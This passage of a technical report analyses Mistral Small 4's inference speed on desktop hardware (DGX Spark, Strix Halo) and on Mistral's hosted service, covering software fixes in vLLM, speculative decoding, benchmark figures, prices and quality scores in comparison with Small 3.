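### Experts in ordinary memory

Someone with one gaming GPU can run a model of this size by keeping most of the experts in the computer's main memory, which the open-source program llama.cpp supports. Hardware Corner's *GPT-OSS 120B* tests this on a machine with a 24 GB RTX 3090 and 64 GB of main memory. It uses OpenAI's model of that name, whose experts are almost the same size and number as Small 4's.

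Hardware Corner first put 13 complete layers on the GPU and left the rest to the processor. The model processed the prompt at 42.5 tokens per second and generated text at 0.9, or about one word per second. It ran faster when Hardware Corner put the attention of every layer on the GPU and moved only the experts of 27 layers to main memory, because every token uses the attention but only a few of the experts.

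The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit for Small 4. The four routed experts per layer amount to 3.6 billion parameters per token, or 2 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter. A desktop computer that reads 85 GB per second from main memory could therefore generate at most about 40 tokens per second. With a dense model of 119 billion parameters, it would have to read 67 GB per token and would generate little more than one token per second. Real speeds would be well below the limit, and long prompts would be slow because they use nearly every expert. Sparsity still makes Small 4 usable on a computer where a dense model of the same size would be too slow. The computer needs about 75 GB of memory in total, so the 64 GB machine with its 24 GB card would only just be large enough.

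BatiAI's *Mistral Small 4 119B GGUF* offers compressed files for llama.cpp in sizes chosen for Apple computers. Mistral published Small 4 in FP8, so a 4-bit copy rounds numbers that Mistral had already rounded, which is a disadvantage compared with similar files for many other models.

### When the software was ready

In March 2026, running Small 4 required compatible software as well as the right GPUs. The attention code in vLLM's released version was written for the vector sizes of DeepSeek's models, which store 576 numbers per token and layer, while Small 4 stores 320. On 17 March, the day after the model's release, a user posted an error log to the thread on NVIDIA's forum in which all five available implementations of latent attention rejected that size. One of them also required the part of each key without position information to have 128 numbers, but Small 4's has 64.

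The workaround was to switch off latent attention, which made the cache 25.6 times as large and limited the context to 40,000 tokens on a machine with 128 GB of memory. By the next day, another user had latent attention working in a development build of vLLM, with a context of 65,536 tokens.

| 2026 | Software | What changed for Small 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 March | Mistral's own build of vLLM | Repairs for tool calls and reasoning |
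| March | vLLM 0.18.0 | Latent attention accepts 320 numbers |
| April | vLLM 0.19.1 | Further repairs for tool calls and reasoning |
| April | vLLM 0.20.0 | New handling of Mistral's output format, faster latent attention |
| May | vLLM 0.21.0 | Speculative decoding for Mistral models |

The release notes for vLLM 0.18.0 list the attention fix as change 36161. Mistral's fix for tool calls, which was still waiting for approval on the day Small 4 came out, is change 37081. The numbers go up over time, so someone had submitted the attention fix before that day, but no released version of vLLM included it yet.

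The other problem was in the parser, the code that separates the model's reasoning and tool calls from its answer. A tool call is a request by the model to run another program, such as a calculator. If the parser fails, the call appears as stray text in the answer and the program never runs. At launch, Mistral directed users to a special build and expected vLLM to adopt the repairs within one or two weeks, but it took longer. In mid-April, users in the same forum thread were still seeing tool calls appearing in answers and were trying to install a further repair by hand. vLLM's guide now specifies version 0.20.0 or later. The release notes for 0.20.0 also list performance fixes for the Triton version of latent attention, which Mistral's NVFP4 command uses.

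Support for speculative decoding came last. A forum user reported in April that vLLM wouldn't load Small 4's helper model, and vLLM 0.21.0 added support for Mistral's helpers in May. Until then, most people who ran the model in vLLM couldn't use the technique, which Mistral had advertised at launch. SGLang users were better off, because its guide includes an option for the helper. SGLang has also merged Small 4 support into its main program, so the model no longer needs a special build there either.

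Speed tests from March and April ran on unfinished software, so they may understate how fast Small 4 runs on the same hardware today. Small 3, which uses ordinary attention, had by then been running on mature code for more than a year.

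## Tests by users on a single desktop machine

The most detailed public measurements of Small 4 on known hardware come from people who run it on a desktop computer, usually NVIDIA's DGX Spark. No published test compares Small 3 and Small 4 on the same machine. The closest comparison comes from an AMD desktop, where Small 4 took about half as long on a short request as a 24-billion-parameter model built on Small 3.2.

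### The DGX Spark and its users

The DGX Spark is a small computer with the GB10 chip, whose processor and GPU share 128 GB of memory. The 71 GB NVFP4 version of Small 4 fits comfortably, but the FP8 version, at about 121 GB, leaves too little room for anything else. The machine's weak point is memory bandwidth, which *Qwen3 MoE on DGX Spark* (2026) gives as 273 GB per second, about a twelfth of an H100's. vLLM (2026) therefore treats it as a machine for one user or a small batch, best suited to mixture-of-experts models in NVFP4.

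When generating one answer at a time, the chip reads 2.5 GB of experts at 4.5 bits per parameter for each token, plus 3.1 GB of attention, routers and output table, all of which Mistral left at 16 bits. The total is 5.7 GB, compared with 6.6 GB in FP8. The NVFP4 version is therefore only about 14% lighter to read per token, although it is 41% smaller on disk. At 273 gigabytes per second, reading 5.7 GB takes 21 milliseconds, which limits the Spark to 48 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

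Spark owners share their results on NVIDIA's forum, and the better posts include the launch command, the software version and the raw output of the test program. Readers can use these details to repeat a test or find out why two tests disagree, which they can't do with Mistral's own claims. The posts also have obvious weaknesses. Each comes from one person with one machine, and the tests typically send only 10 or 20 short requests. Several date from March, when the software wasn't ready, and all of them use NVFP4.

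Selective reporting is another risk. In a forum thread about the NVFP4 release, a user says a test of Small 4 went so badly that they never submitted it to the Spark owners' leaderboard. They don't say whether the problem was speed or quality. According to *Introducing the Spark Arena*, the leaderboard exists because forum posts often left out some settings, and others couldn't reproduce the results.

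### One request at a time

| Software | Speculative decoding | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM, build of 18 March, 2K prompt | off | 33.2 |
| vLLM, latent attention off | off | 27.7 |
| vLLM, latent attention on | off | 28.0 |
| SGLang, 24 March, first run | on | 26.8 |
| SGLang, 24 March, second run | on | 23.4 |
| vLLM 0.21 | off | 28.8 |

All of these speeds are between 50% and 70% of the calculated limit. The two SGLang runs used the same settings but still differ by 13%, so differences of one or two tokens per second mean little.

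Only the 18 March test, reported in *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)*, varied the prompt length. Each answer was 256 tokens long.

| Prompt | Estimated time to read it | Total time | Writing speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2K tokens | 5.4 s | 13.1 s | 33.2 tokens/s |
| 8K tokens | 5.4 s | 13.1 s | 33.0 tokens/s |
| 32K tokens | 10.7 s | 18.8 s | 31.7 tokens/s |
| 60K tokens | 21.5 s | 36.0 s | 17.7 tokens/s |

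On these figures, writing speed nearly halves between 32K and 60K tokens, which would be surprising for a model with such a small cache. At 60,000 tokens the cache is 1.4 GB, which adds 5 milliseconds to a step of about 30 milliseconds, so the speed should fall only to about 28 tokens per second.

The apparent collapse in writing speed probably comes from the reading times in the second column, which are estimates. The user measured only the total time, 36 seconds for the longest prompt, and subtracted the estimated reading time to work out the writing speed. The estimate can't be very good, because it is the same 5.4 seconds for 2K and 8K tokens. If reading the longest prompt took 27 seconds instead of 21.5, the model still wrote at 28 tokens per second. Another possibility is that the new attention code was slow on long texts.

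A later post in the same thread compares speeds with latent attention on and off. Its author warmed up the server, averaged seven runs of 1,000 tokens with the same prompt, and found practically no difference (28.0 and 27.7 tokens per second). The two settings used different builds of vLLM, which could hide a small effect, but a test this short would show hardly any effect anyway. With latent attention off, the cache for an answer of this length averages about 0.3 GB, which takes 1 millisecond of each 36-millisecond step to read. At 40,000 tokens, the longest context the machine could manage with latent attention off, reading the cache would take 86 milliseconds, compared with only 3 with latent attention on. By that calculation, the speeds would be about 8 tokens per second with it off and 25 with it on.

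The code used to run the experts seems to have mattered more. Both runs in that comparison used a routine called Marlin, while the test that reached 33 tokens per second used one from the FlashInfer library. The gain was 18%, though the builds also differed in other ways.

### Several requests at once

In May, after vLLM 0.21 came out, another user posted two runs in *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang*. Each run had 20 requests with 526 prompt tokens on average and 128 answer tokens, without speculative decoding. Total output was 28.8 tokens per second with requests sent one at a time and 74.4 with four kept in progress.

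These two runs are a good test of the formula for how many experts a batch uses, because only the number of requests changed. One request needs 4 routed experts per layer, and four requests together should need about 15. The chip would then read 11.4 GB per step instead of 5.7, which would take 21 milliseconds longer at full bandwidth. The measured time per token rose by 17.7 milliseconds, from 34.2 to 51.9. The calculated increase is slightly too high, possibly because the requests shared a few more experts than chance predicts.

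The 18 March test also included ten simultaneous requests, which produced 100 tokens per second in total. The same method predicts about 110, not counting the time for reading the prompts.

Nobody has posted such a test for Small 3, but its maximum speed on the Spark can be calculated. A 4-bit copy takes up about 14.5 GB and needs at least 53 milliseconds per step, whether it serves one user or a few.

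| Requests at once | Small 4, measured | Small 3 in 4 bits, calculated limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29 tokens/s | 19 tokens/s |
| 4 | 74 tokens/s | 75 tokens/s |
| 10 | 100 tokens/s | 188 tokens/s |

Small 3 wouldn't reach its limit in practice, but even at three quarters of it, Small 3 would produce 141 tokens per second with ten users, well ahead of Small 4's 100. With four users, it would be slower than Small 4. At least with short prompts, Small 4 works well on this machine for one person but poorly for an office.

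### How speculative decoding works

Speculative decoding uses the computing power that decode leaves idle to check guesses from a small helper, called the draft model.

Suppose the answer so far ends with "The cat sat on the". The draft model predicts the next three tokens, "mat", "and" and "slept". The large model then processes the last confirmed token and the three guesses in one pass, and computes its own next token at each position. Its first two tokens match "mat" and "and", but its third is "purred" instead of "slept". The step therefore yields three tokens, "mat", "and" and "purred". A step yields only one token, as in normal decoding, if the first guess is wrong, and four if all three are right. Because the large model checks every guess, a correct implementation doesn't lower the quality of the answer.

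Mistral's draft model for Small 4 is an EAGLE model. EAGLE models are far smaller than ordinary language models because they start from the vector the large model has already computed for the latest token, instead of processing the text from scratch. Small 4's draft model takes up only 390 MB. An output table for 131,072 tokens would need 537 MB even at 8 bits, so the draft model presumably uses the large model's table.

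### Why it didn't help on the DGX Spark

William ran Small 4 with this draft model in SGLang. His prompts were pieces of real conversations, cut or repeated to random lengths of up to 256 tokens. The answers had up to 128 tokens and averaged 78 in his first run. Each step yielded 2.30 tokens on average, so the large model needed 2.3 times fewer passes, which William took as proof that the configuration worked. But he got 26.8 tokens per second, slightly less than the 28.8 that vLLM later reached without a draft model.

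Steps with guesses must have taken longer. After the first token, each token took 36.9 milliseconds, so a step that yielded 2.30 tokens took about 85 milliseconds. The same calculation gives 76 milliseconds for the second run. A normal step in vLLM 0.21 took 34 milliseconds, so a step with guesses took 2.2 to 2.5 times as long, which cancelled the gain from producing more tokens per step.

One explanation is that the four tokens in a step use different experts. For a dense model, checking four tokens requires little more reading from memory than generating one. For Small 4, four tokens should use about 15 experts per layer instead of 4, which doubles the reading. In the vLLM runs, a batch of four requests also put four tokens through the model at once, and this added 17.7 milliseconds.

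| Part of a step with three guesses | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Normal step, measured in vLLM | 34 ms |
| Extra experts for four tokens, measured in vLLM | 18 ms |
| Three passes of the draft model, calculated | 16 ms |
| Total | 68 ms |
| Measured in SGLang | 76–85 ms |

The draft model spends almost all of its 16 milliseconds reading data. Each guess requires reading the model's own 0.39 GB and, if it does borrow the output table, another 1.07 GB.

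The extra experts explain a large part of the lost gain, but not all of it. If only they added time, a step would take 52 milliseconds and the Spark would write 44 tokens per second. Including the draft model's time lowers the estimate to 34 tokens per second, still about 15% faster than vLLM without guesses. The remaining 8 to 17 milliseconds probably come from the software, since SGLang and vLLM use different code and William's build was only days old. The extra experts may also explain less of the loss than the table suggests, because neighbouring tokens in one text share more experts than tokens from separate requests do. Running the same SGLang build with the draft model switched off would settle much of this, but nobody in the thread posted such a test.

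The user who tested vLLM 0.21 expected 40 to 45 tokens per second once that program supported the draft model, which by this estimate is optimistic for text like William's. Fewer than three guesses per step might be slightly faster. If each guess has the same chance of being right, that chance is about 64% at 2.30 tokens per step, and a single guess per step would then give about 36 tokens per second. *Qwen3 MoE on DGX Spark* reports that another sparse model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B, went from 30.8 to 38.4 tokens per second on the Spark with one guess.

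*Local LLM benchmarks on AMD Strix Halo* compares a dense and a sparse model more cleanly. Strix Halo is AMD's counterpart to the GB10 and also has 128 GB of shared memory. The tester ran two Qwen models in the same program, using their built-in draft models to make up to three guesses per step.

| | Qwen3.6-27B (dense) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (sparse) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed without guesses | 11.6 tokens/s | 54.9 tokens/s |
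| Speed with three guesses | 21.3 tokens/s | 67.0 tokens/s |
| Gain | 1.84× | 1.22× |
| Guesses accepted | 72% | 71% |
| Length of a step with guesses (normal step = 1) | about 1.7 | about 2.6 |

The last row is a calculation that assumes three guesses in every step. The guesses were equally good for both models, but the sparse one gained much less. It uses 8 of 256 experts per token, the same share as Small 4, and its steps grew by about as much as Small 4's. The tester attributes the small gain to the draft model's overhead, which matters more for a model whose normal steps are short. Both causes probably contribute, as they seem to for Small 4.

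The gain also depended heavily on the text. For the sparse model, it was 1.48 times on a summary but 1.05 times on a short poem, where many continuations are equally good. William's prompts came from ordinary conversations, so his results may understate Small 4's gain on text such as program code.

With several users, guessing made things worse.

| Requests at once | SGLang with guesses | The same, new scheduler | vLLM without guesses |
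| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23.4 | 27.7 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 36.5 | 39.4 | – |
| 4 | 45.8 | 49.3 | 74.4 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 65.9 | – |
| 10 | – | – | 100.3 |
| 16 | 79.4 | 92.6 | – |

The figures are total tokens per second. At four requests, vLLM without the draft model was at least 50% faster than SGLang with it. Even with 16 requests, SGLang stayed below the speed vLLM reached with ten. With the draft model, four requests with four tokens each put 16 tokens through every layer, which should use about 51 experts per layer instead of about 15 with one token per request. The server also discards the work done on the draft model's wrong guesses. Mistral's download notes recommend the draft model for increasing throughput, but it probably reduced throughput on this machine. The size of the loss is uncertain because the two tests used different software.

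The new scheduler is an experimental option that prepares the next step while the GPU is still working on the current one. It raised output by 8 to 18% in these runs. In a separate test with eight requests and very short answers, it nearly doubled output, from 31 to 59 tokens per second. However, the average wait for the first token with 16 requests rose from 0.43 to 0.70 seconds. Before the change, the server had crashed whenever William tried 32 requests at once. Gains this large from a single setting suggest that the March figures depend as much on SGLang as on Small 4.

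### Other large models on the same machines

Several competing models are about the same total size as Small 4, and people have run most of them on a Spark, a Strix Halo or both.

| Model | Active parameters | DGX Spark | Strix Halo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.1B | 50–60 (one user's estimate) | 56 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 6.1B | 28–33 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 10B | 27–31 | 22 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12B | 20–23 | 10 |
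| Mistral Medium 3.5 | all (dense) | – | 3 |

The figures are tokens per second for one request, all from 4-bit versions. *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-NVFP4 on single DGX Spark* reports 23 for Nemotron with speculative decoding on, which is probably why the model runs so much faster on the Spark than on the AMD machine.

The bottom row shows the value of sparsity most clearly. Medium 3.5 is a dense model with about 125 billion parameters, and its compressed file is nearly the same size as Small 4's (70.5 and 69 GiB). Small 4 generated text 13 times as fast on the same computer. The dense model had a higher combined score in the tester's writing, coding and database tests, with 207 points out of 285 to Small 4's 174. But it generated only three tokens per second, so a 400-token answer would take more than two minutes.

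GPT-OSS's speed is harder to explain. It has the same number of layers as Small 4 and nearly the same experts, yet it generated text about 40% faster on the Strix Halo. *All Benchmark Results*, a separate set of tests on the same type of chip, reports a slightly lower speed for GPT-OSS of 46.8 tokens per second, with a 1K prompt and a 500-token answer, which is still faster than Small 4's 40.

Part of the difference comes from the amount of data each model reads per token. GPT-OSS has no shared expert, and its 4-bit format takes 4.25 bits per parameter. Its file on the Strix Halo is 59 GiB, which implies that the attention weights and the output table are stored at about 8 bits per parameter rather than 16. On that basis, GPT-OSS reads about 3.5 GB per token. Small 4's file averages 5 bits per parameter, so it reads about 3.8 GB per token, which accounts for a difference of 8%.

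The rest of the speed difference must come from how efficiently each model uses the chip's memory bandwidth. The chip can read about 215 gigabytes per second in practice, according to *AMD Strix Halo (Ryzen AI Max+ 395) GPU LLM Performance Tests*. GPT-OSS used roughly 90% of that and Small 4 about 70%. Software is one possible reason, because GPT-OSS had been out for seven months longer and llama.cpp, the program used in these tests, had only recently added support for Small 4's architecture. Latent attention may be another, because it replaces a few large multiplications with more small ones, and each takes time to start. No one has published a breakdown of the time per step that would separate the two causes.

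On the Spark, the format matters more. Small 4's NVFP4 version requires reading 5.7 GB per token, 60% more than the compressed GPT-OSS file, because so much of it stays at 16 bits. This also helps explain why Small 4 generates text faster on the Strix Halo than on the Spark, although the Strix Halo has slightly less bandwidth. The Spark reads prompts faster. With vLLM 0.21, it read a 512-token prompt at 1,365 tokens per second, compared with 363 on the Strix Halo, or 441 with different driver software.

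### The nearest match to Small 3 against Small 4

The same tester had earlier run Magistral Small, the reasoning model that Mistral built on Small 3.2, on the Strix Halo. Magistral Small has the same dense design as Small 3, with 24 billion parameters, so its time per token should be the same. Both tests used 4-bit files of the same type. According to *Methodology*, the model in every speed test on the site reads a 512-token prompt and writes 128 tokens.

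| | Magistral Small | Small 4 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading speed | 389 tokens/s | 363 tokens/s | −7% |
| Writing speed | 15 tokens/s | 40.3 tokens/s | +169% |
| Time for 512 tokens in and 128 out | 9.8 s | 4.6 s | −53% |

The last row combines the two speeds and shows a cut of 53%, more than the 40% that Mistral claims. With this prompt, any answer longer than about 40 tokens would give a cut of more than 40%. Small 4 is no faster at reading the prompt, which is consistent with the earlier calculation for short prompts.

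*AMD Strix Halo (Ryzen AI Max+ 395) GPU LLM Performance Tests* reports that Small 3.1 itself processed prompts at 317 tokens per second and generated text at 13.6 on the same type of chip. Small 4 would need 58% less time by that comparison, but the software used in that test dates from 2025. *All Benchmark Results* reports that Devstral Small 2, another dense Mistral model of this size, generated 14.6 tokens per second after a 1K prompt and 8.9 after a 64K prompt. Three testers have now found that a dense 24-billion-parameter model generates about 14 or 15 tokens per second on this chip.

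This is the best evidence from outside Mistral that Small 4 is much faster for a lone user. It doesn't confirm the 40% figure, because a desktop with slow memory favors the sparse model. Both models have similar fixed delays, which make up a small part of each step when reading from memory takes 20 or 60 milliseconds. On two H100s, reading takes only 1 to 4 milliseconds and the delays make up a much larger part, which is why the calculated lead there was closer to 1.8 times than to 2.7.

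Speculative decoding could also narrow the gap. It sped up the dense Qwen model by a factor of 1.84 and the sparse one by a factor of 1.22. If Small 3 and Small 4 gained as much, respectively, Small 4 would write 1.8 times as fast as Small 3 on the Strix Halo instead of 2.7 times.

Users who turn reasoning on will notice the length of the output more than any of this. In the Strix Halo coding tests, Small 4 with reasoning set to "high" used its entire 4,096-token limit on reasoning and returned an empty answer. At 40 tokens per second, that takes about 100 seconds. When the tester raised the limit to 20,480 tokens, the model solved the task.

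### Number formats on a server GPU

Fsas Technologies' *LLM Inference Performance Benchmark* (2026) covers Small 3 on server hardware, which is half of the missing comparison. The company, which belongs to Fujitsu, used vLLM 0.19 to test four Mistral models on one RTX PRO 6000, an NVIDIA card with 96 GB of memory. It ran Small 3.1 in FP8 and Small 3.2 at 16 bits, but not Small 4. Small 3.1 and Small 3.2 have the same architecture, so the results show how much the number format matters.

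| | Small 3.2, 16 bits | Small 3.1, FP8 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One user | 31.4 tokens/s | 56.0 tokens/s | 44% less time per token |
| Peak, 256 tokens in and 256 out | 2,873 tokens/s | 6,503 tokens/s | 2.3× |
| Peak, 2,000 tokens in and 1,024 out | 935 tokens/s | 2,394 tokens/s | 2.6× |

The FP8 test also stored the cache at 8 bits, which leaves room for more requests. Together, these changes produced gains about as large as those Mistral claims for Small 4, without any change to the architecture. If Mistral ran Small 3 at 16 bits and Small 4 in a smaller format, the format could account for much of both claimed gains. There is no evidence that Mistral did this, but the number format is the most important detail missing from its description of the tests.

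The NVFP4 version of Small 4 would fit on the same card, leaving about 15 GB for the cache at Fsas Technologies' memory setting. Small 3 can also run on it in any of the three formats, so comparing the two models directly would take one GPU and a few hours.

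## Measurements of Mistral's hosted service

Mistral hosts Small 4 on its own servers and charges customers per token. It sold Small 3.2 the same way until 31 July 2026, so for a few months outsiders could time both models on its service. In measurements from April 2026, Small 4 was no faster for each user than Small 3.2 and may have been slightly slower.

### How an outside timing works

Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the benchmarking firm measures the speed of commercial services as a customer would experience it. Every six hours, a program on Google's servers in the central United States sends requests to each service and records when the tokens arrive. In a given run, every service gets the same prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and the same longer tasks that take the model several turns. The program keeps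 several requests in progress at once to imitate normal use. The published speed is an average over the last five days.

The firm introduced this method on 3 November 2026. In April, it published the median speed over three days for prompts of about 10,000 tokens, timed from the arrival of the first tokens. The new speed covers the whole request, including the wait for those tokens. If a service takes 1 second to start and then writes 500 tokens in 4 seconds, the old method gives 125 tokens per second and the new one gives 100, so speeds from before and after the change can't be compared.

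Speed measurements of a hosted service don't show how many GPUs the model runs on, which number format it uses, whether a draft model proposes tokens in advance, or how many other customers' requests share the batch. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* states that the results aren't meant to show the best possible performance of any hardware.

The firm tries to get the same service as everyone else. Its terms forbid providers from processing its requests in smaller batches than ordinary traffic, which would speed up each request, and it repeats tests from accounts that don't carry its name. The readings are therefore probably close to what paying customers got. But the normal batch size, which would be the most useful number for comparing two models, is still unknown.

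### Small 3.2 and Small 4 in April 2026

The technology news site Dataconomy still shows the April figures on its pages *Mistral Small 3.2*, *Mistral Small 4 (Non-reasoning)* and *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)*. It credits the data to Artificial Analysis, whose own pages now show later measurements.

| Mistral's service, April 2026 | Small 3.2 | Small 4 without reasoning | Small 4 with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
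| Date of the data | 2 April | 9 April | 10 April |
| Speed in the text of the page | 155.2 tokens/s | 120.3 tokens/s | 141.9 tokens/s |
| Speed at the top of the page | 197 tokens/s | 157 tokens/s | – |
| Time to first token, in the text | 0.57 s | 1.34 s | 2.78 s |
| Tokens written for the firm's test index | 4.5 million | 3.9 million | 52 million |

Two of the pages each give two different speeds without explaining why. Small 4 is 22% slower when comparing the figures in the text and 20% slower when comparing those at the top of the pages. Taking 155 from one page and 157 from the other would make the models look equally fast. The top of the Small 3.2 page also contains a careless error, giving the time to first token as 294 seconds, which must be milliseconds.

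A 20% difference is too small to support a strong conclusion. Small 4 uses the same parameters in both modes, so on the same servers it should generate text at about the same speed in each, but the two measured speeds differ by 18%. Reported speeds for Small 3.2 also vary. *Mistral Small 3.2 vs Ministral 3 3B*, from LLMBase, another site that collects such data, lists it at 135.2 tokens per second.

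A gain as large as Mistral claims would be easy to detect, though. If the 40% cut in completion time had come entirely from faster token generation, Small 4 would have needed to generate about 259 tokens per second, compared with Small 3.2's 155. With LLMBase's lower figure for Small 3.2, the required speed would be 225 tokens per second.

Completion time also includes the wait for the first token. By the figures in the pages' text, a 500-token answer takes 0.57 + 500 / 155.2 ≈ 3.8 seconds with Small 3.2 and 1.34 + 500 / 120.3 ≈ 5.5 seconds with Small 4 without reasoning. Cutting Small 3.2's time by 40% would give 2.3 seconds.

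Mistral compares the length of Small 4's answers only with those of other companies' models. The last row of the table adds a comparison with Small 3.2. With reasoning off, Small 4 used 13% fewer tokens than Small 3.2 on the same set of tests, but this did not make up for its slower writing. At the April speeds, writing all the answers one after another would take 9.0 hours with Small 4 and 8.1 hours with Small 3.2.

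Small 4 had been out for less than four weeks at that point, and Mistral's service got faster later in the year. The second and fourth rows below come from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4* and *Mistral Small 4 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, and the third comes from its comparison with a Google model. The dates are approximate because they are inferred from the version of the test index on each page.

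| Small 4 on Mistral's service, 2026 | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 142 tokens/s | 120 tokens/s |
| August or September | 165 tokens/s | 142 tokens/s |
| September or October | 158 tokens/s | 153 tokens/s |
| October or early November | 172 tokens/s | 162 tokens/s |

With reasoning off, the model's speed rose by 35% between April and the last reading. The sizes in its configuration hadn't changed, so the gain must have come from the hosted service, for example through better software, different hardware, smaller batches or fewer customers. By the last reading, a 500-token answer took about 4.0 seconds, close to Small 3.2's 3.8 seconds in April.

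Small 4 generated text faster with reasoning on in all four rows. One possible reason is speculative decoding, if the draft model predicts step-by-step reasoning more easily than ordinary answers. The firm varies its prompts because of such differences. Mistral hasn't said whether its service uses a draft model, so this explanation is only a guess.

### The same speed with more users

These measurements don't refute Mistral's claims, because Mistral never stated that its own service used either of the setups behind them. A provider that switches to a more efficient model can answer each user faster, or it can keep the same speed and serve more users on each GPU.

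Suppose the four H100s from the earlier calculation must give every user 100 tokens per second, with 8,000 tokens of context per request. Each step can then take at most 10 milliseconds, in which each GPU can read 33.5 GB. A copy of Small 3 uses 23.6 GB of that for its parameters, leaving 9.9 GB, enough for the caches of 7 requests. Four copies, one on each GPU, can therefore serve 28 users. One copy of Small 4 spread over the same four GPUs, with the cache copied to each, can serve about 50.

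An outside tester would measure 100 tokens per second for both models, although the operator now serves almost 80% more people with the same hardware. Traffic between the GPUs, which the example leaves out, would reduce that gain somewhat. Mistral had good reason to prefer this option in April, because Small 3.2 was already well above the median of 97.8 tokens per second for models of its size, and few people read faster than that.

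The readings don't support Mistral's speed claim either, because a model with no efficiency gain could have produced the same readings. They show that customers who moved from Small 3.2 to Small 4 on Mistral's service in April shouldn't have expected to get their answers 40% sooner.

The comparison can no longer be repeated, because Mistral has retired Small 3.2. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 3.2 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists one remaining provider, the hosting company DeepInfra, which runs the model in FP8. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 3.2* appears to give a speed of 33 tokens per second. Part of the drop from 155 comes from the new way of measuring, but that alone can hardly explain a factor of almost five. The same model can evidently run several times slower at one company than at another, so comparing DeepInfra's Small 3.2 with Mistral's Small 4 would mostly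 measure the difference between the two companies.

### What the prices suggest

If Small 4 is much cheaper to run, one might expect Mistral to charge less for it. It charges more.

| Price on Mistral's service, per million tokens | Small 3.2 | Small 4 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | $0.10 | $0.15 | 50% |
| Output | $0.30 | $0.60 | 100% |

A thousand requests, each with a 7,500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, cost $0.90 with Small 3.2 and about $1.43 with Small 4. If Small 4 let Mistral handle three times as many requests on the same hardware, and Mistral had passed on the whole saving, the price with Small 4 would have been $0.30.

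This counts slightly against a large efficiency gain, but prices are poor evidence of costs. Epoch AI, a research institute, makes this point about OpenAI's and Anthropic's charges for long prompts. Mistral can charge more for Small 4 because it gives better answers than Small 3.2, whatever it costs to run. Competition would normally push the price of an open-weight model towards the cost of running it, since anyone may host it. About twenty companies offer GPT-OSS 120B, but Artificial Analysis lists Mistral as the only provider of Small 4, so Mistral has no competing host to push its price down.

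The median price for open models with between 40 and 150 billion parameters is $0.30 for input and $0.90 for output. Small 4 costs half as much for input and a third less for output. Many of those models use more parameters per token, so one would expect a very sparse model like Small 4 to cost less. But one would equally expect a low price from a company that wants customers for a model with middling scores.

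### Short answers or fast tokens

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put Small 4 with reasoning at 1.7 minutes per task on its test index. The median for open models of similar size was 4.6 minutes, 2.7 times as long. Small 4 generated 23.9 million tokens over the whole index, while the median was 63.8 million, also 2.7 times as many.

The match matters because the firm doesn't time the tasks. It divides the number of tokens per task by the speed it has measured on the service:

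time per task = tokens per task / tokens per second

If Small 4 writes 2.7 times fewer tokens than a typical competitor and takes 2.7 times less time, it generates tokens at about the same speed, and nearly all of the time saved comes from shorter output.

The split is only rough, because the time per task gives some tests more weight than others, while the token total adds everything up equally. Nearly half of the 6,252 test runs are knowledge questions, which count for only 15% of the index. The median model for time also may not be the median model for tokens. Earlier in the autumn, under the old timing method, speed still made a clear contribution. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* gives 179 tokens per second against a median of 106, which made Small 4 1.7 times as fast as the median. It also gives a total of 54 million tokens against a median of 100 million, which is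 1.9 times as many as Small 4 wrote.

Named competitors allow a cleaner comparison. The token counts below come from the firm's statement on the release of Small 4, which the cryptocurrency exchange OKX reposted. The speeds come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparação de modelos médios de IA de pesos abertos (40B-150B)*, a later list of medium-sized open models. The last column gives the calculated time each model would need to write all its output, one answer after another.

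| Model, with reasoning | Tokens written for the index | Speed on hosted services | Time to write them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 4 | 52 million | 160 tokens/s | 90 hours |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78 million | 185 tokens/s | 117 hours |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 91 million | 139 tokens/s (without reasoning) | 182 hours |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 110 million | 143 tokens/s | 214 hours |

Small 4 would finish a task well before Nemotron, which generates 2.1 times as many tokens and does so 11% more slowly. It would also finish before GPT-OSS, even though GPT-OSS generates tokens faster. Most of Small 4's lead in time per task comes from its shorter output, so that lead is weak evidence about the architecture.

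Short output can also mean that a model stops early. The formula for time per task counts failed tasks the same way as solved ones, and most of the tasks in the current index are too hard for Small 4. A model that stops after a few wrong steps gets a better time than one that continues and succeeds. This may not explain the difference, since the median model of this size does about as badly on the index. Still, 1.7 minutes is better understood as the time Small 4 spends on a task, whether or not it solves it.

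People waiting for a reply will care more about when the answer starts. In November, the first token of the actual answer arrived after 14.5 seconds with reasoning and 1.6 seconds without. At 150 tokens per second, the difference of about 13 seconds is enough for roughly 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The median for similar models was 6.5 seconds, but that includes models that don't reason.

By early December, Artificial Analysis had measured a wait of 15.6 seconds with reasoning and 3.4 without. The wait without reasoning had doubled within weeks, another sign of how much the service itself varies. The firm's older pages list a wait of only about 0.8 seconds with reasoning because that figure is the time to the first token of any kind, which was a reasoning token.

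The choice of mode changed the wait by a factor of nine in November, far more than any speed gain Mistral has claimed for the architecture.

### How good the answers are

The firm's Intelligence Index measures the quality of a model's answers by combining the results of several tests into a score of up to 100. According to the statement that OKX reposted, the models' scores on the version in use when Small 4 came out were as follows.

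| Model | Score at Small 4's release |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 122B, with reasoning | 42 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, with reasoning | 36 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, with reasoning set to high | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4, with reasoning | 27 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23 |
| Mistral Small 4, without reasoning | 19 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 15 |

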